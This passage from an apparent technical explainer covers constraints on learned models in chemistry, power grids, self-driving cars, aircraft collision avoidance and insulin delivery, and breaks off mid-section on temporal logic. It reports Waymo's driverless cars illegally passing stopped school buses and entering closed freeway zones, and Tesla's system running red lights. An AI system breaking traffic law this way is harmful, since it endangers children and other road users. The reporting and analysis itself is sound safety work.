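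Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested this shortcut on liquid water with two versions of the same network, one predicting forces directly and the other computing them from an energy. On a scale of violations from 0, for forces that come exactly from an energy, to 1, the direct version scored only 0.004. But in a simulation of isolated water, where total energy should stay constant, it raised the temperature by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), or some 7,000 degrees per nanosecond if the rate persisted. With ORB, which had not been trained on this water data, the water heated up ten times faster. With forces computed from an energy, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value.

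Small energy errors are usually corrected with a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds towards a chosen temperature. Here a thermostat can mask the error but does not remove its cause. A gentle thermostat left the water 13 degrees too warm. A strong one held the right temperature but slowed the mixing of the molecules about fivefold, so the simulation had to run longer, which cancelled the time saved by using direct forces. Bigi and colleagues also tried a thermostat that controls only the total energy of motion. The average temperature was then right, but oxygen and hydrogen atoms, which have the same temperature in real water, did not in the simulation. The oxygen atoms were about 10 degrees too warm and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold. With ORB, oxygen was 70 degrees too cold and hydrogen 36 degrees too warm.

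The error also affects the search for stable arrangements of atoms. A program finds one by following the forces downhill until they vanish, but direct forces can lead it round in a loop with no lowest point. In tests on water, accurate direct models reached reasonable structures, especially with a cautious search method, while an inaccurate one failed badly. Bigi and colleagues also cite findings that direct models predict crystal vibrations poorly, and a 2025 study in which the violations grew with the size of the simulated system.

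Their own solution uses one network that predicts both an energy and direct forces. The simulation runs on the direct forces but corrects them every eighth step with forces computed from the energy. The results were practically the same as with a fully energy-conserving model, and the simulation took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. Developers can also train a network on direct forces first, which takes less computation, and then switch to forces computed from an energy for the final part of the training.

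### Does scale replace built-in physics?

Turning a molecule in space does not change its energy, and the forces on its atoms simply turn with it. For a network f and any rotation g, this means

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Equivariant networks are built so that rotating the input molecule rotates the predicted structure in the same way. They were long the standard choice for molecules, but AlphaFold 3 instead learned from training structures shown in many random orientations, a method called data augmentation. Because AlphaFold 3 outperformed more specialised models, many researchers concluded that enough data and computing power make built-in symmetry unnecessary.

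*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one, both trained to predict how simulated rigid objects fall and collide. With few examples, the equivariant network was much better, but data augmentation closed that gap. With practically unlimited examples and equal computation, the equivariant network still had about half the error at every amount of computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. According to the paper's fitted curves, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

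This is weaker support for built-in symmetry than it appears. Equivariant networks use current chips less efficiently, and two models with the same nominal amount of computation could differ tenfold in training time, which might cancel most of the advantage. The ordinary network's error also fell slightly faster as the computing budget grew. If both curves continued, they would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. However, the difference in slope is well within the uncertainty, so they may never meet.

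Brehmer and colleagues built the rule that objects keep their shape into both networks, because early trials without it went substantially worse, so even the ordinary network did not have to learn all the physics. The experiment compares more built-in structure with less on a single task, and it does not show what happens with molecules.

The distinction Bigi and colleagues draw between rotational symmetry and energy conservation explains much of the dispute. Data augmentation works for rotation because a rotated example is another correct example, but it doesn't work for energy conservation, which is a relation between the derivatives of the forces that no rearrangement of the training examples can show. Developers could penalise violations during training, but a full check requires about three evaluations of the model per atom, or 3,000 for a system of 1,000 atoms.

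The strongest evidence that learned models can outperform hand-written physics comes from docking, which means fitting a ligand into a protein. *PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 programs on structures published since 2022. In a test with 718 ligands, the learned program SurfDock succeeded in 78% of cases, against 55% for Discovery Studio and 48% for Glide, two established commercial programs based on physics. AlphaFold 3 reached about 60% without being given the location of the binding site, which the other three programs received.

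Errington and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier. They prepared the protein structures as drug companies normally do, for example by adding missing hydrogen atoms, and three conventional programs then outperformed three learned ones on every measure. The learned programs they tested are now outdated, so PoseX is better evidence of how current programs compare. But PoseX does not include GOLD, which performed best in the earlier study, and the quality of preparation may still affect the size of the difference between learned and conventional programs.

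PoseX does not show that learning makes physics superfluous. Many of the learned programs produced clashes, which Jiang and colleagues greatly reduced with a final step that uses conventional physics to move the atoms to a lower-energy state. Reversed handedness was common among the co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3, with the exception of Boltz-1x, which uses steering.

Scale and data augmentation bring models close enough to rotational symmetry for most purposes, and Bigi and colleagues consider the remaining errors negligible or easy to control. Flat rings no longer seem to need enforcement either, at least in the best of five attempts. Boltz-2's best attempts contain no handedness errors, while OpenFold-3's contain dozens. Clashes between chains remain frequent in both models, and since repairing them takes almost no computation, there is little reason to wait for larger models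 to remove them. Energy conservation is the clearest failure. Bigi and colleagues expect the resulting heating to weaken as models improve, but a simulation repeats even a tiny error millions of times.

A model can pass all these checks and still be far from capturing how molecules behave. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examined the rarer structures that Boltz-2 can produce for several proteins. Many of the changes in shape were physically reasonable, but the predictions were biased towards shapes close to the crystal structures in the training data. The paper also cites tests in which researchers altered a binding site so that the ligand should no longer fit, but co-folding models still placed it there. Repairing the clashes in such a prediction would make the structure physically valid, but it would still wrongly show the ligand bound to the protein.

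## Operating and safety limits in grids, vehicles, aircraft and medicine

Unlike a weather model, which only predicts what the atmosphere will do, a model that runs power plants, steers a car or doses insulin proposes an action. The operating limits on such actions combine a natural law, which determines what the action does, with a margin that people chose beforehand by deciding how much danger to accept. For example, current heats a power line, and the hot metal expands and sags towards the ground. Physics determines how far the line sags at 1,000 amperes, but somebody decided that it must stay, say, seven metres above a field. If the required clearance were eight metres, the same line would be allowed to carry less current. Engineers can miscalculate the physics, or they can choose a margin that is too small or wastefully large.

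### Matching supply to demand

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power plants must produce at every moment what customers use plus what the lines lose. If they produce too little, the missing energy is drawn from the generators' rotation. This slows the generators, and a large enough drop in speed causes outages. Each plant also has a maximum output, and each line has a maximum load.

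Suppose that two plants serve a demand of 100 MW and the first can produce at most 60. A learned model proposes 62 and 35, which exceeds the cap and leaves 3 MW of demand unserved. Projection looks for the nearest admissible answer, the one that

minimises (p₁ − 62)² + (p₂ − 35)² subject to p₁ + p₂ = 100 and p₁ ≤ 60

Without the cap, the two plants would share the missing 3 MW equally and produce 63.5 and 36.5 MW. The distance grows as p₁ moves away from 63.5, so the best value the cap allows is p₁ = 60, and the nearest admissible answer is 60 and 40 MW. Cutting each number to its own limit would give 60 and 35 MW, with 5 MW still missing.

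*Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses a simpler repair. It clips each plant's output to its limits, shares the remaining imbalance among the plants in proportion to their operating ranges, and repeats this up to 15 times. If both plants have the same range, the second rises from 35 to 37.5, then 38.75, approaching 40. With more plants, the repair can reach an admissible answer that is not the nearest one. The nearest answer is also not always the cheapest. If the second plant had the cheaper fuel, it should produce far more than 40.

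Real grids are harder, because nobody can choose which line the power takes. It spreads over all of them according to

P = G·V₁² − V₁·V₂·(B·sin θ + G·cos θ)

where P is the flow into one end of a line, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its two ends, θ is the difference in timing between the two alternating voltages, expressed as an angle, and G and B are properties of the line. Finding the cheapest plant outputs that satisfy these equations and every limit on plants, lines and voltages is called AC optimal power flow. The projection layer of Grontas and colleagues needs a convex set of admissible answers, and these curved equations do not produce one. The set can even have holes in it.

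### DC3 and its successors

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) is the usual starting point for learned dispatch. In its method, the network first outputs only some of the quantities, and a solver computes the rest from the equations. In the example above, the network would choose 62 for the first plant and the solver would set the second to 38. A correction then lowers the first plant's output towards its limit in small steps, with the second plant's output rising to match, until they reach 60 and 40.

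Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on a grid with 57 nodes. In 97 of 100 cases, its solutions cost on average 0.22% more than those from PYPOWER, a conventional solver. In the other three, they cost up to 5.5% less because they slightly violated constraints. Solutions from a plain network trained with penalties were about 3% cheaper than the solver's on average because they did not balance supply and demand.

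DC3 was about ten times faster than PYPOWER, mostly because it ran on a graphics chip, which handles many cases at once. On an ordinary processor, DC3 took 0.91 seconds and PYPOWER took 0.95. Electricity markets may need a new solution as often as every five minutes, according to *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), so a one-second solver is fast enough for a grid this small. Speed matters for larger grids and for operators checking thousands of possible situations. Zhang and colleagues also put a power-flow solver inside the neural network, but they use only its last few rounds to compute the training signal. They report much faster training than earlier methods, near-zero violations and costs within 3% of the optimum.

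Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, repair the network's proposed dispatch without a solver. For every level of demand within 25% of normal, a simple formula supplies a dispatch that is guaranteed to be admissible. If the network's proposal is inadmissible, the program searches the straight line between the two dispatches by repeated halving. For example, suppose the safe dispatch is 50 and 50 and the proposal is 62 and 38. The midpoint, 56 and 44, is admissible, so the program tries 59 and 41. That is also admissible, so it tries 60.5 and 39.5, which is not, and it eventually closes in on 60 and 40.

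They tested this on two local networks with solar panels, where the aim was to lose little power in the lines and discard little solar power. The gap in the table is how far an answer falls short of the optimum.

| Method | Admissible, 33 nodes | Gap | Admissible, 129 nodes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 47.7% | 0.08% | 8.8% | 0.43% |
| Network with penalties | 87.2% | 1.71% | 69.4% | 3.19% |
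| Penalties and exact projection | 100% | 1.89% | 100% | 3.37% |
| Penalties and halving | 100% | 1.95% | 100% | 3.72% |

Halving took 3 to 7 milliseconds on average, and exact projection took 89 to 159. Most of the gap in cost appears when the penalties are added, not when the answers are repaired. Part of that increase may not be real, since inadmissible answers can appear to cost less. Zhu and colleagues did not try repairing the plain network's answers, which might have worked better than either repaired version in the table.

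The number of admissible answers among test cases does not show how large the worst violation could be. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, calculated upper bounds on the violations for every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of normal, on grids of up to 793 nodes. The bounds were larger than the worst violations among 5,000 test cases. Training the networks against such bounds made the bounds smaller. In the networks that predict plant settings, the worst violation of a plant's output limit fell by at least 55%, but generator voltages could still fall outside their limits by up to a tenth of the normal voltage on some grids. "Verified" here means that the size of the violation has a known upper bound, which can be well above zero.

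Giraud and colleagues also measured how much time it takes to match supply and demand exactly. Networks that predict plant settings and leave the rest to a power-flow solver were 40 to 140 times faster than full optimisation. Networks that predict all voltages directly were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster, but supply and demand no longer matched exactly.

### Days unlike the training data

Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, trained three methods on loads within 10% of normal and then tested them under changed conditions. The table gives the share of admissible answers.

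| Conditions | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Load moved to other places | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

All three use the physics of the grid in some form. PINN includes the equations in its training loss, and DeepOPF predicts some quantities and reconstructs the others. Only FSNet searches for an admissible answer each time it is used, which probably explains why it kept working.

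Afrin and Ardakanian then added a feedback loop to all three. A power-flow calculation predicts how the grid would behave under the proposed settings. The program then measures the violations, shifts the settings to reduce them and tries again, up to 40 times. With the loop, every answer became admissible under all conditions. A case took 64 to 70 milliseconds on average, against 220 for a conventional optimiser. However, the loop is not guaranteed to succeed, and its search does not take cost into account. The test grid had only 14 nodes, which represent part of the American grid in 1962.

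*ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern on a grid of 118 nodes. A rise in power demand increased a plain network's prediction error from 0.7% to 78% on a simplified version of the problem. Violations stayed low only for the two methods that use the new constraints when making predictions.

Learned dispatch models can fail when the same grid is described differently. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) made changes such as renumbering a grid's nodes or entering one plant as two smaller ones. The answer should stay the same, but all 17 configurations they tested failed at least six of 13 such tests. Fifteen were untrained networks, which can only show whether a design guarantees consistency, and the other two were trained models. In a separate experiment, they trained four models on the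 varied descriptions, with penalties for violations, and every prediction still broke the grid's constraints.

Conventional solvers are also getting faster. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (2026) reports speedups of up to 66 times at costs 0.8–2.4% above the optimum, but it acknowledges that a modern solver on a graphics chip may seem fast and trustworthy enough to make learned dispatch unnecessary. For now, the strongest argument is for a learned first guess followed by a calculation that uses a model of the grid. The guess still has to be good, because Donti and colleagues found that their plain network's answers were too far from admissible to help a conventional solver get started.

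### A safe distance to the car ahead

The safe following distance for cars is a much simpler limit that can be derived in a few lines. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules in mathematical form. Under RSS, a following distance is safe if the rear car will not hit the front car even when the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time before braking.

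Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front car, ρ the rear car's reaction time, a its greatest acceleration, b the braking it is sure to achieve, and B the hardest braking of the front car. Then:

- During the reaction time the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ.
- It then needs another (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b to stop.
- The front car stops within v_f² / 2B.

The gap must cover the difference:

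d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, d is zero. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a reaction time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² by the rear car and 8 m/s² by the car in front, the distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the second term falls to 27.6 and the distance to 12.8 metres.

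The formula is the same in both cases, but changing one assumption changes the safe gap by a factor of three. Suppose a company assumes its car can brake at 8 m/s² and lets it follow at 12.8 metres, but worn tyres allow only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes fully, the rear car hits it after about two seconds while travelling some 39 km/h faster. Raising the reaction time to one second increases the original 40.4-metre gap to 56.5 metres. If the reaction time is unchanged but the front car hits a parked lorry and stops dead, there is no stopping distance to subtract and the safe gap is 65.4 metres.

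RSS has a similar rule for two cars approaching each other in one lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks the RSS rules by formal proof, explains that both cars share the duty to avoid a collision and that the safe distance again assumes the worst behaviour throughout the reaction time. With the first set of numbers, each car needs 65.4 metres to stop, so both must begin to respond by the time they are 131 metres apart.

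Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a mathematical theorem that a car that obeys the rules avoids collisions. The proof derives a safe distance from assumptions, but does not show that the tyres will grip. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) summarises the goal as guaranteeing only that a car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. Whether a court would divide the blame in the same way depends on traffic law.

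### How a safety filter works

A car can use the RSS distance as the monitor in a safety filter. The learned planner controls the car while the gap is large enough, and the filter applies the brakes when it is not. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of filter. A shield in the narrow sense is a monitor, generated automatically in advance from a model of the system, that overrides unsafe actions. Model predictive shielding allows an action only if a backup manoeuvre could still bring the machine to safety afterwards.

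A third kind uses a control barrier function, b(x), which is zero or positive in every safe state x. The filter limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe region. It picks the action u that

minimises ‖u − proposed action‖² subject to db/dt ≥ −α·b(x)

where db/dt is the rate at which b changes under the action u and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. This is a projection, like the one for the two plants.

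For a cart approaching a wall, b could be the distance to the wall in metres and α could be 0.5 per second. The condition then limits the cart's speed to half that distance per second, which is 5 m/s at 10 metres and 1 m/s at 2 metres. If the learned controller proposes 3 m/s, the filter allows this at 10 metres but reduces it to 1 m/s at 2 metres. The limit falls towards zero as the cart gets closer, so the cart slows down and never touches the wall.

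This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the filter's distance reading and its model of how the cart moves. If the distance sensor reads half a metre too much, the filter still receives a reading of 0.5 metres at the wall and allows 0.25 m/s, so the cart hits the wall. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s, but the filter allows that speed 10 metres from the wall. This second mistake is in the filter's formula, which assumes that the cart can change its speed instantly, so no check of the learned controller would have revealed it.

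Designers can allow for known errors by subtracting the largest expected sensor error from every distance reading and basing the speed limit on the weakest braking the cart might have. The cart then stops further from the wall and moves more slowly. But a margin for half-metre errors does not help if the sensor misses the wall entirely. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can fail together with the planner if both rely on the same corrupted camera, map or estimate of the machine's state. If low sun blinds a vehicle's only camera to a lorry ahead, the planner treats the road as empty and the filter allows the vehicle to continue. A filter with its own radar might still detect the lorry.

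A correct safety filter can still interfere with good behaviour. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested filters on small drones that had learned to keep apart, under unreliable satellite positioning. One filter overrode the drones' actions whenever a single-step safety condition failed, which disrupted their learned multi-step avoidance manoeuvres. An alternative method left the manoeuvres intact by giving the learned policy worst-case estimates in place of the uncertain positions. The test was unusually hard on the filter, because the policy had trained without it and the drones could choose among only a few coarse actions. The alternative also loses the independent check, because the learned policy chooses the final action.

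### Collision avoidance in the air

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At short intervals, it uses the position, heading and speed of its own aircraft and of an intruder to recommend one of five actions: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early version stored the advice for each situation in a table that was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a small fraction of the memory.

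These networks became a standard test for verification methods. Many of these methods check one decision at a time. For example, they check that the network never advises a strong turn when the intruder is far away. But a near collision results from a series of decisions, each of which may look reasonable, so a closed-loop check has to include how the aircraft moves after each piece of advice.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) makes such a check. It rounds the network's inputs so that only a finite number of situations remain, then works backwards from near collisions to see whether any permitted starting position leads there. The search was meant to prove the system safe, but it found many cases in which the original networks, without rounding, allowed near mid-air collisions, even assuming perfect sensors and perfectly executed turns. Some involved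 more extreme speeds than random simulation had found. The method proved safety only for the rounded system and in more limited situations.

With rounding, the network behaves like a large lookup table, so the method works for networks of any size. The finding concerns an early prototype, not equipment built to DO-386, the ACAS Xu performance standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2020. Aircraft software must also generally satisfy DO-178C, a development standard under which programmers trace each part of the code to a written requirement. The individual parameters of a neural network do not correspond to any requirement, so developers need other evidence that the network works as intended.

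### Insulin that nobody can take back

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, which damages the body over the years, and too much can make them unconscious within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. The insulin keeps working for hours after delivery, and the pump cannot remove it.

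Some systems therefore limit insulin-on-board, the amount that is still active. If the limit is 4 units and 2 units are still active, the system reduces a proposed dose of 3 units to 2. A fixed limit suits some hours better than others, because a person who has just eaten needs more insulin than one who is asleep. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the limit in real time, with separate strategies for fasting and for the hours after a meal. It builds on an earlier safety layer that keeps the controller from overreacting. The layer is a safety filter, and it requires information on how quickly insulin wears off in the patient and whether the patient has eaten.

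Developers have compressed an existing insulin controller into a neural network, as was done with ACAS Xu. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of trials, describes AIDANET, in which a small network replaces the usual optimisation and needs about 300 times less storage. In 99% of cases, its small automatic doses differed from the original controller's by less than 0.032 units. Below a glucose level of 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous, the doses were identical. Six adults used it for a week and spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL. These results are encouraging, but the ACAS Xu prototype also reproduced its table well, and a one-week trial with six people includes few of the unusual situations in which a copy might go wrong.

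Regulators treat such controllers as medical devices. In the United States, the federal regulation 21 CFR 862.1356 sets special requirements, including clinical data, for software that adjusts insulin automatically. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that adjust a treatment based on their own measurements.

### Why trial and error is a poor teacher here

A model that learns by trial and error starts to avoid an action only after it has led to a bad result, which for these limits means a crash, a burnt-out transformer or an unconscious patient. Rare disasters are as hard to discover this way as they are in tests, and until the first one occurs, the model's experience suggests that the action is safe. Insulin also acts with a delay, so the pump may have delivered several more doses by the time glucose falls too low, and the record does not show which dose was excessive.

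Training in simulation avoids the harm. DC3 learned this way, without solved examples. Its network proposed a dispatch, and the equations were used to calculate which limits it would break, so no real line was put at risk. This works well for grids because engineers know the equations. Patients differ from one another and from day to day, so a simulated patient is a rougher guide. If a simulator uses the wrong braking force, the model learns the wrong following distance, which a filter with the same error would also permit.

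Developers can also put the filter in place before learning starts. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) counts it as an advantage that shields can protect the machine during training as well as in use, although many take expert knowledge to build. According to *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter may speed up learning by eliminating training runs that end in unsafe states. However, a model trained with a filter may come to rely on it and try a dangerous action every time because the filter always blocks it. Removing the filter after training is then a bad idea.

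Learning from experience in the field is useful within safety limits. An insulin pump can learn that its owner usually eats at seven, and a car can learn which lane moves fastest, without having to discover those limits by exceeding them.

### The price of caution

Longer gaps between cars reduce the number a lane can carry. At 20 m/s, a lane of cars 4.5 metres long carries about 1,600 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres, and about 4,200 with gaps of 12.8 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to pull into a long gap, and the cautious car must then fall back again. Unnecessary braking is also risky, because the car behind may not brake in time.

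Caution in medicine can directly harm the patient, for example when an algorithm withholds insulin that the patient needs. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a trial in which 36 adults used an automated system for 12 days. Its developers had made its conventional dosing algorithm less aggressive than their earlier version. The median time in the target glucose range was still higher than with ordinary pump treatment, at 69% compared with 61%, and the time with low glucose was 1.6% compared with 3.5%, or about 23 minutes a day compared with 50. The trial did not include the earlier version, so it does not show how much the caution reduced time in range.

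Better measurements can shorten the safe distance without adding danger. The figure of 40.4 metres comes from assuming that the car may brake at only 4 m/s². If regular tests of its brakes and tyres, and a good estimate of the road's grip, establish that it can always brake at 6 m/s² or more, the safe distance falls to 22 metres.

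## Traffic law and self-driving cars

A car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still break the law. Passing a stopped school bus at walking pace, with no child near the road, exceeds no physical limit and hurts nobody, but every American state forbids it. Of all conduct laws, traffic law has the best evidence on automated systems, because thousands of driverless cars already use public roads and cameras on school buses record many of their violations.

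### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other traffic has to wait. Between May and November 2025, schools in Atlanta reported six cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, for driving past buses that were showing these signals, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

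One of these incidents, on 22 September, led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to open an investigation in October. According to the agency's notice opening the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

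In Austin, Texas, the school district had documented 19 incidents involving Waymo cars by 20 November, including one in which a student was still crossing the street. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would keep its cars off the road during those hours, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall.

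Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The cars did not have to visit a garage, because Waymo had already sent new software to all 3,067 of them between 5 and 17 November.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form Waymo filled in for NHTSA, gives the company's own explanation of the fault. The software has features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the path. With the fix, clearing the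 path no longer takes priority over waiting. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

The explanation does not seem to cover every case. Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's count goes back to May. Violations also continued after the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December. The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Its transport manager told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported totals of 23 for Austin and nine for Atlanta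 in late January.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a human told it that the way was clear. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, reconstructed the incident from video in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

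The bus was picking up students on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, whose staff advise the cars. A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

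The Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, without a crash. A correct rule in the car's software could not have prevented this violation, because the agent had told the car that the condition requiring it to wait was absent. The software could have given more weight to the car's own cameras, or kept the car waiting until a second person confirmed the answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has worked. The agency wrote that most of the reported incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, and that it had not yet found their causes. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles.

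That majority implies more violations than the Austin and Atlanta school districts had made public. They had reported about 25 incidents by the time of the update and only seven or eight more by the end of January. If NHTSA's total includes the first 25, at least 26 others must have happened after the update.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. But a citation requires a recording and a police officer who acts on it, so Waymo's cars could have broken traffic laws since March without being cited.

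In January Waymo also claimed that its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". In the same statement, which appears in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, it said that human drivers in Austin had once illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo's two dozen violations are far fewer, but its cars are also a tiny part of the city's traffic, so these totals don't establish the claim, though it may well be true. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo and human drivers.

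### Was a learned component at fault?

Public documents do not show how far learned components caused the violations. The recall report attributes the fault to a change in how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Developers of self-driving cars usually use learned models for this, but Waymo did not say whether the changed part was learned, or whether the priority that let a car drive on was written by a person or emerged from training. In the January incident, a human gave the wrong answer, but it is unclear why the software needed human input about a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms.

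The case therefore suggests that it is hard to add a legal rule to a large system that already works. It is poor evidence that models break traffic law because they are learned. Waymo's engineers knew the rule, and their cars generally stopped. A change to one component then altered what the cars did after stopping, and a repair for that fault left others in place.

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is a more likely example of learned violations. Tesla announced in 2024 that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the system in about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving against traffic. These reports do not prove that imitation of human drivers was the cause, and a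 human driver was supposed to be supervising in each case. NHTSA is separately investigating how the system performs in sun glare, fog and dust. It upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis after about a year and a half and a review of nine crashes, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

### Closed freeways

Waymo had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. It stopped freeway service because of them in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. NHTSA described the defect as software that may let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo resumed freeway trips later that year.

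On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back everyone behind them. Another Waymo car tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

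California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets in California, and it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

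### Why recorded driving is a poor guide to the law

A model that imitates human drivers also learns their rolling stops and their speeding. Suppose that 70% of drivers roll through a stop sign at 5 km/h and the other 30% stop. A model that minimises the squared error of its predicted speed will predict the average, 3.5 km/h, and so will roll through the stop sign every time. A model that reproduces the full distribution of speeds would stop about 30% of the time.

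Developers can remove the violations from the recordings before training. But to find them in millions of hours of driving, they need a program that recognises a violation, so somebody must already have written the rule as a constraint. In this example they would also lose 70% of their recordings of stop signs.

Traffic law also varies by place in ways that are not visible in the scene. In Texas, traffic in both directions must generally stop for a stopped school bus. In Germany, drivers may pass a bus standing at a stop with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace. Most American cities allow drivers to turn right on red after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. A model trained on driving data from a mix of these places may learn a compromise between their rules that is illegal in all of them.

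Rare situations are a third difficulty, for testing as much as for training. Suppose that the two cars in the Austin parking lot had 200 encounters with buses in four hours and behaved correctly in all of them. By the 3/n rule for tests without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, and at 3,000 encounters, a rate of 1.5% would mean 45 violations a week. A test this short can expose a gross failure, such as a sensor that misses the stop arm on one make of bus, but it is unlikely to detect a fault that, like the one in the recall, depends on the movements of other traffic.

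### One rule in temporal logic

Developers who want to build in a traffic rule have to formalise it first. Most researchers use temporal logic, which adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic. The school bus rule needs five statements, each of which is true or false at any given moment:

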